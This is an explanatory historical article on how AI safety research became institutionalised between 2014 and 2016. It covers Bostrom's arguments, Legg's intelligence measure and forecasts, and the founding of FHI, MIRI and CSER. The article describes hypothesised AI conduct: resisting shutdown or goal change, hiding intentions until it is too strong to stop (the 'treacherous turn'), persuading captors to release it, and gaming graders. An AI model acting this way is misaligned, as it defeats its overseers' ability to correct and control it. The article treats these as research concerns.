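# Early institutional efforts to study risks from superintelligence, 2014 to 2016: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

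## What was feared, and who studied it before 2014

Between 2014 and 2016, research on the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) gained backing from companies, universities and wealthy donors. Until then a few philosophers, mathematicians and self-taught writers had done most of it, at two small institutes and on internet forums. By the end of 2016 DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought, employed a group of safety researchers. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, had opened with safety among its stated aims. Cambridge University had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Future of Life Institute, a young charity near Boston, had awarded several million dollars in grants.

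These people shared a vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do practically any intellectual task a person can do. A superintelligence would greatly outperform the best human minds in almost every field. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in machine ability, which would happen because each improved AI system would be better at designing the next. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what their designers intend and avoid serious harm.

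Reinforcement learning, a machine learning method, trains an agent by trial and error to find the behaviour with the highest expected total of future rewards, where later rewards usually count for a little less. The reward function is the rule that scores the agent's behaviour, so it defines what training pushes the agent to pursue. When DeepMind trained a program on Atari video games in 2013, the reward came from the game score. The designers choose the reward function, but the agent may find a way to score well that they didn't expect.

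### The core argument

The worry needs no malice on the machine's part. It runs like this:

1. A capable system pursues the goal it has. Skill at planning helps with any goal whatever, and does not by itself improve the goal.
2. Goals are hard to specify. People cannot write down everything they care about, and a system that pushes hard on the written version may sacrifice whatever the writer left out.
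3. More capable systems are harder to correct. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist a shutdown or a change of goal, because afterwards the original goal has less chance of success. The abler the system, the better it can act on that reason.

If the system is a superintelligence, an ordinary mistake in step 2 becomes an existential risk, since nobody gets to fix it afterwards.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave careful versions of the first and third steps. His orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom added that such simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

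Bostrom's thesis allows for a highly intelligent machine whose goal is to count sand, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and be unable to grasp them. This answers the objection that such a clever mind would notice that counting sand is pointless. But the thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so the second step of the argument has to establish how likely engineers are to build a bad one.

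His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such aim, because even an agent that places no value on its own existence can do more for its goal if it is around. Keeping the goal unchanged is another, though Bostrom allowed exceptions. An agent might, for instance, rewrite its goals so that others can trust its promises, or drop a part of them that isn't useful enough to justify the storage it takes up. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to earlier papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro.

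In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) later combined the steps in a story about an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor. While the AI is weak, the best way to please the sponsor is to be helpful, but once it is strong, putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain is a surer way. Bostrom argued that an AI that thought of this early might hide the idea until nobody could stop it. He called this a "treacherous turn". If so, good behaviour in tests of a weak system would be poor evidence of how the same system would behave once it was strong.

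The argument depends heavily on the machine becoming that powerful. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, laid out the reasoning premise by premise and listed separately the premise that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth, people included, under its control. Someone can accept all three numbered steps but doubt that premise, and so expect damaging accidents instead of extinction.

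### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of an intelligence explosion was almost fifty years old by 2014. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was also hopeful, and is quoted on the quotation site organism.earth as saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

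The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was much gloomier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had passed over the most disturbing consequences. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their output before anyone used it. Vinge argued that confinement would fail, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to release. Vinge also did not expect laws to stop the technology, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He offered few remedies beyond suggesting more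 work on machines that extend human thinking.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned these speculations into a subject whose parts people could work on separately. His colleague Anders Sandberg recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that Bostrom set out in 2009 to write a book on existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Oxford University Press published the resulting book in 2014.

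In the preface, Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that human fate would depend in the same way on what a machine superintelligence did. People would have one advantage, he wrote, because they would build it. But he thought that controlling what it would do, which he called the control problem, "looks quite difficult". He added that "it also looks like we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

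He did not argue that a big breakthrough was near, and he thought superintelligence only "somewhat likely" to arrive within the century. He also wrote that many of the book's points were "probably wrong", but he considered the usual view, that people could safely ignore the matter for now, substantially worse.

### Two institutes and a forum

Bostrom wrote the book at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he had founded at Oxford University in 2005. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, funded it. Martin gave the university over £70 million in all, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and a small portion paid for a few people at FHI for three years. In its early days FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Martin's school at Oxford provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, roughly £200,000 a year, and another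 £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014.

Much of FHI's early research had little to do with AI. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of improving human abilities, and Sandberg admits that staff took on less relevant topics to bring in money. AI became a main subject only in 2011. That January, FHI held its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

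The institute grew rapidly, then quarrelled with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The foundation Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million in 2018, and at its peak it had around 40 staff. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation" by the faculty's bureaucracy, but not everyone inside the institute shared that view. Ough quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, who wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough also describes a resignation letter in which a senior researcher told Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford has given no detailed account of its side.

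The other institute was older and further removed from academia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and was its only researcher until 2004. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013, as MIRI (2013) announced.

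When MIRI changed its name, it also shifted its work from persuading people to doing mathematics. Its *2013 in Review* describes five workshops that year on problems such as how a program could rewrite itself and still trust its own reasoning. They drew 35 researchers, three of whom held university posts at the level of assistant professor or above. At the end of 2013 MIRI, based in Berkeley, California, had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, reported that the most common complaints from the accomplished researchers he approached were that the work was not formal enough or was too hard to follow.

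Money was less of a problem. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports contributions of $1,237,557 for 2014. About a fifth came from the Thiel Foundation, the investor Peter Thiel's charity, and other large sums came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. MIRI hired two more researchers in April 2014, had four by March 2015, and described its research problems for outsiders in a technical agenda.

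One of the two, Nate Soares, is now its president. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. Adler's review highlights the book's point that an engineer who loses a spacecraft can pay for another attempt, whereas a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone. This is close to Bostrom's argument about having a single chance.

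LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, connected FHI and MIRI. MIRI ran the forum, which grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI had helped launch in November 2006. LessWrong was about how to reason well, and AI risk was a constant theme. About 1,600 people answered its readers' survey in 2013, far more than worked on AI risk professionally. By the institutes' own accounts, they had about three people between them in technical AI safety posts at the start of 2014.

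### Why people began to listen in 2014

Deep learning, which uses many-layered programs called deep neural networks that learn from examples, had started to work. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used one to win ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising photographs, with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Companies then hired people who could build such networks. In the summer of 2014 an interviewer introduced Bostrom's book by noting that deep learning had spread from Google to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter, that Facebook had a new AI laboratory, and that Google had bought DeepMind and agreed to a safety and ethics board (preserved in Noema as *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*).

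On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in the British newspaper *The Independent* titled *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, after a film then in cinemas. They wrote that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history, and could be the last unless people learned how to avoid the dangers. They argued that AI's effects would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it. They complained that little serious research on the question was being done outside four non-profit institutes: FHI, MIRI, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

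Russell's name probably mattered most to AI researchers, because he had co-written the field's standard textbook. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted when it publicised the article, so the four were not a random sample of scientific opinion.

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July and in the United States in September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, praised it publicly. Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Bostrom had begun writing it three years before the ImageNet result, so it was not a response to deep learning, but it came out just as readers had a reason to want it. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial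 intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Imperial College London published the remark with a reply from one of its AI professors.

MIRI did little to bring about the surge in public interest. It cut back its outreach in 2014 and credited the surge mostly to others, above all Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and the two newer institutes.

### Timeline, 2012 to 2016

- 2012: Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk starts.
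- October 2012: A deep neural network from Toronto wins the ImageNet contest.
- 30 January 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- December 2013: DeepMind reports a program that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- March 2014: Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others found the Future of Life Institute.
- 1 May 2014: Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their article.
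- July 2014: *Superintelligence* appears in Britain.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute holds a conference in Puerto Rico and releases an open letter.
- 15 January 2015: The institute announces Musk's pledge of $10 million for AI safety research.
- July 2015: The institute names the winners of its first grants.
- October 2015: Bostrom speaks about AI at the United Nations.
- 11 December 2015: OpenAI announces its founding.
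- March 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.
- June 2016: Researchers at DeepMind and FHI publish a paper on agents that people can safely interrupt.
- June 2016: Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- August 2016: Russell opens the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.
- October 2016: The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opens in Cambridge.

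## Shane Legg's case for preparing before the capability exists

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was arguing for early work on AI safety well before the publicity of 2014. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. He never published his case in one place, but made parts of it in a doctoral thesis, a lecture, blog posts and an interview from 2008 to 2011. Roughly, he argued that a superintelligent machine would be enormously powerful and that somebody might well build one by 2030. He thought nobody was on course to know how to make it safe by then, and that companies and governments that recognised the problem late would probably panic.

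The claim about power comes from the thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Legg wrote in Lugano, Switzerland, under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Most of it is mathematics, but at the end Legg considered what a superintelligent machine would mean for people. He wrote that it would come close to "something approaching absolute power", because by definition it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He thought careful preparation might avert a disaster and even bring great prosperity. The research won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

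### Intelligence as a single number

Legg had in mind a definition that he and Hutter had distilled from psychologists' descriptions of human intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expresses this definition as a formula.

Legg and Hutter start with an agent and an environment that take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent responding with an action. In their Two Coins Game, the agent's action is to guess how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Its observation is how the coins land, and its reward for a correct guess is both coins. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

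The agent's intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The rule may include some randomness.
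- μ is an environment. It fixes the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A long string of random digits almost never has a short program.
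- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The environments in E need weights because E is infinite, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence should be preferred. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everybody answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the first four numbers just as well and gives 58.

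To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, all taken from Legg and Hutter. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. The third is chess. Perfect play in any of the three earns 1, and the complexities and results below are illustrative.

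| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Strong all-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating actions | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Score (Υ)** | | | **0.001** | **0.250** | **0.338** |

The chess program plays the hardest game perfectly but comes last. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic agent that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. The slide is meant to test planning. An agent that looks only at its next reward will rest, but under the paper's own reward rule, an agent that climbs at every opportunity collects more than five times as much as one that always rests.

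Nobody can calculate the real score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accepted that turning the measure into a practical test "is not straightforward". The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights can determine which agent scores higher. If chess made up half of the total in the toy example, the chess program would beat the simple learner.

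The measure is still used in theoretical work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to put human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuous scale, which avoids the need for an exact boundary between them. At the top of the scale is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which has the highest possible score but could not run on any real computer.

### From a high score to power

An agent with a high score achieves its goals in many different situations. That is close to what people ordinarily mean by power, so Legg could say that a superintelligent machine would be powerful "by definition". The formula also doesn't distinguish good goals from bad ones. An agent rewarded for causing a disease scores as high as one rewarded for curing it, if both are equally good at getting the reward. Bostrom separated intelligence from goals in the same way in his orthogonality thesis a few years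 later.

However, a machine could score very well on the formula and still be hopeless in the human world, because an environment that complicated has a tiny weight in the sum. In the toy example, the all-rounder could lose all its ability at chess and its score would fall by less than a thousandth of a point. It is reasonable to expect a superb general learner to cope with complicated environments too, but this is a prediction about real machines and doesn't follow from the definition.

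The environment also determines which actions are available. A system that can only move chess pieces has no power over anything else, however clever it is. Betz's extra premise, that a superintelligence would have the means to take control of resources, rules out this kind of limit. Legg seems to have thought such limits would matter little. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, he wrote that if you are a superintelligent machine on a mission, "there is very little that can stop you".

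A capable agent with many options can still fail through bad luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who gives the player a $10 note each time the player says yes, but who will shoot the player for saying yes in the thirteenth round. An intelligent player learns to say yes and dies, while a less intelligent one who misses the pattern may survive. Intelligence as they define it makes an agent likely to succeed across many situations. It doesn't give the agent absolute power, but Legg's worry doesn't require that.

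### The Halloween lecture and the forecasts

After his thesis, Legg moved to the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London, and met Hassabis at the university in 2009. On 31 October that year, he lectured on machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College, London. The listing on the events site Upcoming described the lecture as a tour of the theory and ended with the question of whether building such a machine is a good idea.

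Legg's answer came on the last of 43 slides, under the title "the Halloween Scenario". Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, wrote it down two days later:

1. By the early 2020s, desktop computers that perform a million billion operations a second are widely available.
2. AI researchers have powerful algorithms that explain and reproduce what deep belief networks, an early kind of deep learning, can do.
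3. Neuroscientists understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.
4. Many groups therefore work on brain-like designs for AGI. Some get promising results, and with them access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops.
5. There is still no practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes.

Wood saw a danger that an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent when somebody moved it to a faster machine. Wood doubted that anyone could redirect the world's AI researchers towards safety, and thought it reckless to count on AGI taking longer.

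The fifth item proved right, because the early 2020s passed without such a theory. The computing forecast was also good, since an American supercomputer called Frontier officially reached a billion billion operations a second in 2022. Legg was less accurate about the route to advanced AI. Today's leading systems learned mostly from enormous quantities of text and owe little to a detailed understanding of the brain, and companies reached them through a series of larger and larger training runs.

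Legg estimated when AGI would arrive in a blog post of December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. For ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average of his estimates, and a 90 per cent chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, a researcher, commented that anyone so confident needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both AI and neuroscience with AGI in mind, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted that they were probably a biased sample.

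Legg left the forecast unchanged in December 2011, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. This time he described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, peaking at 2025 with a mean of 2028. He didn't say when the curve begins. If it begins at the end of 2011, the chance of AGI is 50 per cent by about 2027 and 90 per cent by about 2036. Six months earlier, he had given an interviewer 2028 and 2050 for those same probabilities. The midpoint of his forecast barely moved, but he doesn't seem to have had a settled view of how late AGI might be.

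Legg also expected that within eight years there would be a "proto-AGI", a single system with basic, mostly learned abilities in vision, sound, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022. It could caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm, but it arrived later than he predicted and did not process sound.

At the time, people had good reason to discount forecasts like Legg's. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts', or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Legg's predicted date, 2028, was 17 years away when he repeated it in 2011. His forecast stands out because he has hardly changed the date since.

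### The 2011 interview

The interviewer was a member of LessWrong who was emailing experts to ask about the risks from AI. Legg's replies appeared on the forum in June 2011. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

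He was similarly unsure about an intelligence explosion. He expected that the people who built a human-level system would first scale it up, and that the machine would then probably start improving itself. Self-improvement might go very fast, or it might be impossible because each gain in intelligence could require far more computing power than the last.

Legg thought awareness of the risks was "too low", but he warned that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, big companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and set off an arms race. *Google & DeepMind*, a post on Harvard University's blog network, repeated this warning in January 2014, when Google bought Legg's company.

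The warning is a reason to start early, however long the research takes. Researchers can share what they find while AGI still looks remote, but once it looks close, rivals have reasons to keep quiet and hurry. However, persuading a government that a machine would bring something like absolute power also gives that government a reason to want it first.

Legg said more money would help, but he saw the main obstacle as cultural. He thought the study of AGI's risks would remain a fringe subject until people took seriously the idea of human-level AGI within their own lifetimes.

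### Safety work on a machine nobody had designed

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so they could hardly say how to make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

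This is hard to reconcile with Legg's case for preparing first, because if most of the preparation depends on knowing the design, there may be only a short time in which to do it. One reader of the interview replied that understanding AGI and building it are separate activities, so researchers could study a range of possible designs and check that they were safe before anyone built them. That works for some problems. A researcher can watch a very simple agent to learn how a badly chosen reward function distorts its behaviour. But nobody in 2011 could have tested ways of monitoring a large language model, because no such models existed.

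Legg had suggested a way round the difficulty in a 2009 blog post about funding safe AGI. He had the impression that the Singularity Institute wanted one centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system, and he thought that relying on a single, highly constrained project meant "almost certain failure". He proposed a parent company run like a venture capital firm, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

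The plan addresses the chicken-and-egg problem by doing the general work early and the specific work late. It also requires the parent company to recognise when to slow down and to be far enough ahead of everyone else to do so. If a rival outside the company is just as close, the leading team has to choose between doing safety work and keeping its lead, as in the race Legg described two years later. DeepMind followed only part of the plan. It set up a safety group, but it was one of several laboratories pursuing AGI.

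### The objection that it was too early

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day have too many people, but nobody has landed there yet. Ng was claiming both that dangerous AI was very far off and that research on it could not yet be productive.

Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a closer analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable, while nobody was doing the same to create a crowded Mars. He also pointed out that when to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the earth in 50 years, people would not wait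 49 years before working on it.

Russell's reply answers Ng's first claim well, and later events have also counted against that claim. The reply is less effective against the second. Engineers can design life support for Mars in advance because they know what human lungs need, whereas safety researchers in 2015 did not know what kind of system they would have to make safe. Legg had conceded much of this in 2011. Still, "very shaky" does not mean useless, and early work also trained researchers and produced a list of problems, both of which the field would have needed whatever the design turned out to be.

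### Legg's forecast and the laboratories in 2026

Legg's predicted date for AGI has barely changed since 2009. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that he now gives a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. He expects full AGI, which could also do exceptional things such as devise new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later. His 2009 and 2011 forecasts were for "roughly human level" AGI, a vaguer target, which makes the match between the dates slightly less impressive.

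Legg's ideas about safety have become more specific now that there are systems to apply them to. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed building AI that has a good model of the world, a good understanding of human ethics and reliable reasoning. Before acting, the system would predict the consequences of its options and judge them against ethical principles that people had given it. People would also check its reasoning, which is only useful if the reasoning they see actually determines what the system does. He could not have worked out this proposal in much detail in 2011, when no system could reason in words about what it was going to do.

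Other specialists think there is very little time left. In a talk at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, reported by Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement, though Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told the same audience that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control.

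Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

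## Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Shane Legg thought the main obstacle to safety research was cultural, because few people took the prospect of AGI seriously. In November 2012, Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who all had established reputations, proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Price held the university's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. Rees, an astrophysicist, was the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Tallinn was a software engineer who had co-founded Skype.

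The worry about AI seems to have come mainly from Tallinn. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) described sharing a taxi in the summer of 2011 with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as of heart disease or cancer. In February 2012 Tallinn lectured in Cambridge on AI and the future of humanity for the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). Rees had a broader concern and, according to CSER's *About us*, had been warning that this is the first century in 45 million in which one species controls the planet's future.

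### The announcement and the European application

The University of Cambridge opened its announcement with I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, though the centre was also to cover biotechnology and other dangers. The press also led with AI. Hui (2012) began *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* by asking whether computers could take over the world, and quoted Price's prediction that intelligence would "escape from the constraints of biology" in this century or the next. At that point the centre had no premises and no long-term funding.

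Price then approached FHI in Oxford about applying for grants together. In January 2013 they sent the European Research Council a proposal called "A New Science of Existential Risk", for a five-year programme under Price, Rees, Nick Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) describes a large recent application, almost certainly this one, that would have cost around £5 million and paid for a full-time director and eight or nine postdoctoral researchers.

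While they waited, the founders put together an organisation. The university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER. Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers joined an advisory board. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed much of FHI's daily business, became part-time acting manager. Tallinn, who was also donating to FHI and MIRI, gave £60,000 in seed money, some of which paid Oxford for a share of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time.

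The proposal passed two rounds of assessment but failed in the last. CSER reported that it was "highly ranked". In the LessWrong discussion *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the proposal a long shot because the applicants had asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn also failed.

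One reader of the forum found it strange that the founders were seeking grants instead of giving their own money and time. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that they were giving both, but that Price and Rees were not rich enough to pay for a research centre. He added that an organisation funded by respected academic bodies probably looks more reputable than one funded by its own organisers. This fair point explains why CSER kept applying to funders that had no category for its subject.

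### Two years on small gifts

In April 2014, seventeen months after the announcement, CSER had not begun its research programmes. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Nick Beckstead, an FHI colleague who was collecting information for donors, that his first priority was raising money. His second was recruiting influential people, because he wanted the centre to have enough power in universities and politics to turn research into policy. All three founders had other full-time jobs. They had given CSER's first public lecture in February, and Rees was organising two workshops for senior scientists and policymakers.

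CSER had little money for a centre with such a prominent board. Beckstead recorded £24,000 on top of Tallinn's gift, which let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and work there four days a week. Someone had promised £50,000 a year, probably for three years, but a postdoctoral researcher cost about £70,000 a year, so CSER needed about £20,000 more each year to hire one. FHI, by comparison, was spending about £700,000 a year and paying 12 staff. Two private donors, Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York, agreed to support workshops, lectures and grant-writing for a year.

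Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a lone researcher would be a weak test of the idea. He wanted a full-time coordinator and at least two postdocs. He was preparing an application to a large foundation for £1.5 million, and an answer was expected in November 2014.

### The programme on extreme technological risk

CSER had secured funding by the spring of 2015 and advertised for up to four postdocs, the first of whom started that September. The largest grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, founded by the investor John Templeton. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the amount as $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018, or about $915,000 a year, with Price as project director.

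The project defined an extreme technological risk as a catastrophic threat from a new technology such as AI or engineered organisms. According to the grant description, most such technologies could give a few people the power to do enormous harm, whereas AI might remove that power from human control altogether. The researchers were to start with a rough model of what managing these risks requires, test parts of it, and revise it. CSER expected that studying the risks together in one centre, with close links to technologists and policymakers, would produce insights that separate specialists would miss.

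CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) set out three of the subprojects. One dealt with how to value preventing a disaster that is very unlikely but total. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles this badly. Suppose a technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody. With seven billion people alive, that is 7,000 expected deaths a year, far fewer than die on the world's roads. If the calculation also includes future people, and about 130 million would otherwise be born every year for the next million years, the same risk amounts to about 130 million expected lives lost a year, roughly a hundred times the number of road deaths. Which calculation to use is partly a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with the value of creating or preventing lives.

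The second subproject started from the hypothesis that the culture of science is badly suited to managing such risks. Scientists usually want strong evidence before they accept a claim, but when the claim is that an experiment could cause a pandemic, waiting for that evidence may be disastrous. The third subproject covered how to make a technology's developers more alert to its risks without discouraging them from innovating, and what could be learned from earlier attempts to govern technologies. A fourth strand, horizon scanning, covered systematic ways to collect and combine experts' opinions about coming dangers.

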